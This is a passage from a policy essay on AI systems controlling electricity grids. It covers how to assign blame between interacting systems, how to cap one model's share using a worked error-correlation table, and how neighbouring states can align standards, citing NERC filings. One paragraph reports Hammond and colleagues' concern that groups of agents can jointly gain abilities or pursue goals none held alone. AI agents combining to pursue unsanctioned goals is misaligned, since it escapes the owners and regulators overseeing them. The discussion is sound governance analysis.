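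Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about large groups of agents. They argue that small errors can build up as agents pass work to one another, and that harmless-looking agents can together gain abilities or pursue goals that none of them had alone. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If a town loses power because the northern system reduced a flow and the southern system overcompensated, both owners can truthfully say that their system followed its instructions. This worsens accountability asymmetry, because the consequences may not clearly fall on either owner.

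The law could make responsibility clearer by requiring both systems to keep logs timed by a common clock. If one system departed from the joint plan, its owner would pay first and could recover money from the other owner later. If both systems followed the plan, the owners would split the cost equally. An equal split may not reflect how much each system contributed to the outage, but the people who lost electricity shouldn't have to wait years for experts to work that out.

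The German petrol stations and the Hugging Face incident are both evidence against relying on the number of systems alone, but neither shows that a single system would be safer. The case for several systems seems sound where inspectors have measured how differently the systems fail and engineers can withdraw any one without disrupting the others.

### How much one model may control

For safety, the share of the market that depends on one model matters more than a single company's share, which is what competition authorities usually measure. Rival companies can build their products on the same model, and brand names don't reliably show when they have, as the close match between the Google and Writer models suggests. The regulator should require suppliers to disclose the underlying model and should also compare the systems' errors.

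Limiting each model's share means that a less reliable system makes some of the decisions. Suppose the best system fails in 1% of cases and its nearest rival in 2%, and that two grids face similar decisions 40 times a day. Assume that failures have a correlation of 0.9 between two copies of the same system and 0.3 between the rivals.

| Systems in the two grids | Times a year that only one grid errs | Times a year that both err |
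|---|---|---|
| The best system in both | 29 | 132 |
| The best system and its rival | 310 | 64 |

Using two different systems halves the number of errors that affect both grids at once but causes many more that affect only one. With these figures, using two systems is worthwhile only if an error in both grids does more than about four times as much harm as an error in one. That is plausible for load shedding, where a grid in trouble relies on its neighbour for help, but much less so for scheduling repairs. A limit should therefore apply only to dangerous powers such as load shedding, leaving owners free to choose the best tool for the rest.

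The limit on one model's share of the market could depend on how much sudden loss of capacity the grids can withstand. In the earlier example, the northern engineers could carry 900 megawatts without the AI system and 1,050 with it. If the south has the same figures and both grids use one model, suspending it removes 300 megawatts of capacity at once. If the region can cover only 200 megawatts at short notice, one model would not be allowed to run both grids. A fixed percentage of the market would be easier to write into law, but it would be too strict for some regions and too loose for others.

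A small country may have only one suitable supplier. It could then rely on that supplier but give the model less authority, for example by barring it from shedding load in both grids on the same day.

### Systems in different states

Finally, suppose a national border runs between the grids. The northern constitution requires a referendum before an AI system may shed load on its own, but the southern one has no such rule. A southern system that no northern voter has approved could still cause a blackout in the north. The northern parliament can't forbid the southern owner to use it, and a northern court would struggle to enforce an order against the owner.

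But the north controls its own end of the connecting lines, so it can limit its imports without the south's agreement. While an unapproved AI system controls the southern grid, the north might import no more power than it could lose at once without cutting anyone off. If its reserve is 200 megawatts, the limit would be 200 megawatts. The limit could rise once the southern owner passes the northern tests. Limiting imports makes electricity more expensive for northern customers, and a sudden swing in the south could still disturb the shared frequency or voltage.

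States can also adopt the same technical rule separately. In its *Notice of Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC submitted the coordination standard and eight others to the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The US regulator had approved the coordination standard in 2015. In Québec, Coordonnateur de la fiabilité's *Normes TOP-IRO* (2017) submitted a related standard to the energy regulator. That standard makes coordinators responsible for acting or directing others to act. A filing doesn't guarantee adoption, but it shows how neighbouring jurisdictions can use the same text without sharing a constitution.

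The shared text for AI systems could be short, but it would need common definitions of a failure and a takeover, an agreed plan for the connecting lines, and a duty to warn the neighbour before a new model version takes control. NERC requires coordinators to review their joint procedures every year and to get written agreement from everyone who would have to act. Most AI models change more than once a year, so an update that affects the connecting lines should trigger a new review.

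Each state could keep its own vote, decided by its own majority. The north shouldn't treat a southern referendum as the consent of northern customers, but it could accept southern test results if its own inspectors had watched some of the tests. A neighbour that refuses inspection and changes its model without warning is harder to deal with. The north can then reduce the flow or disconnect, but before threatening either, it should check that it can meet demand on a winter evening without the connection.
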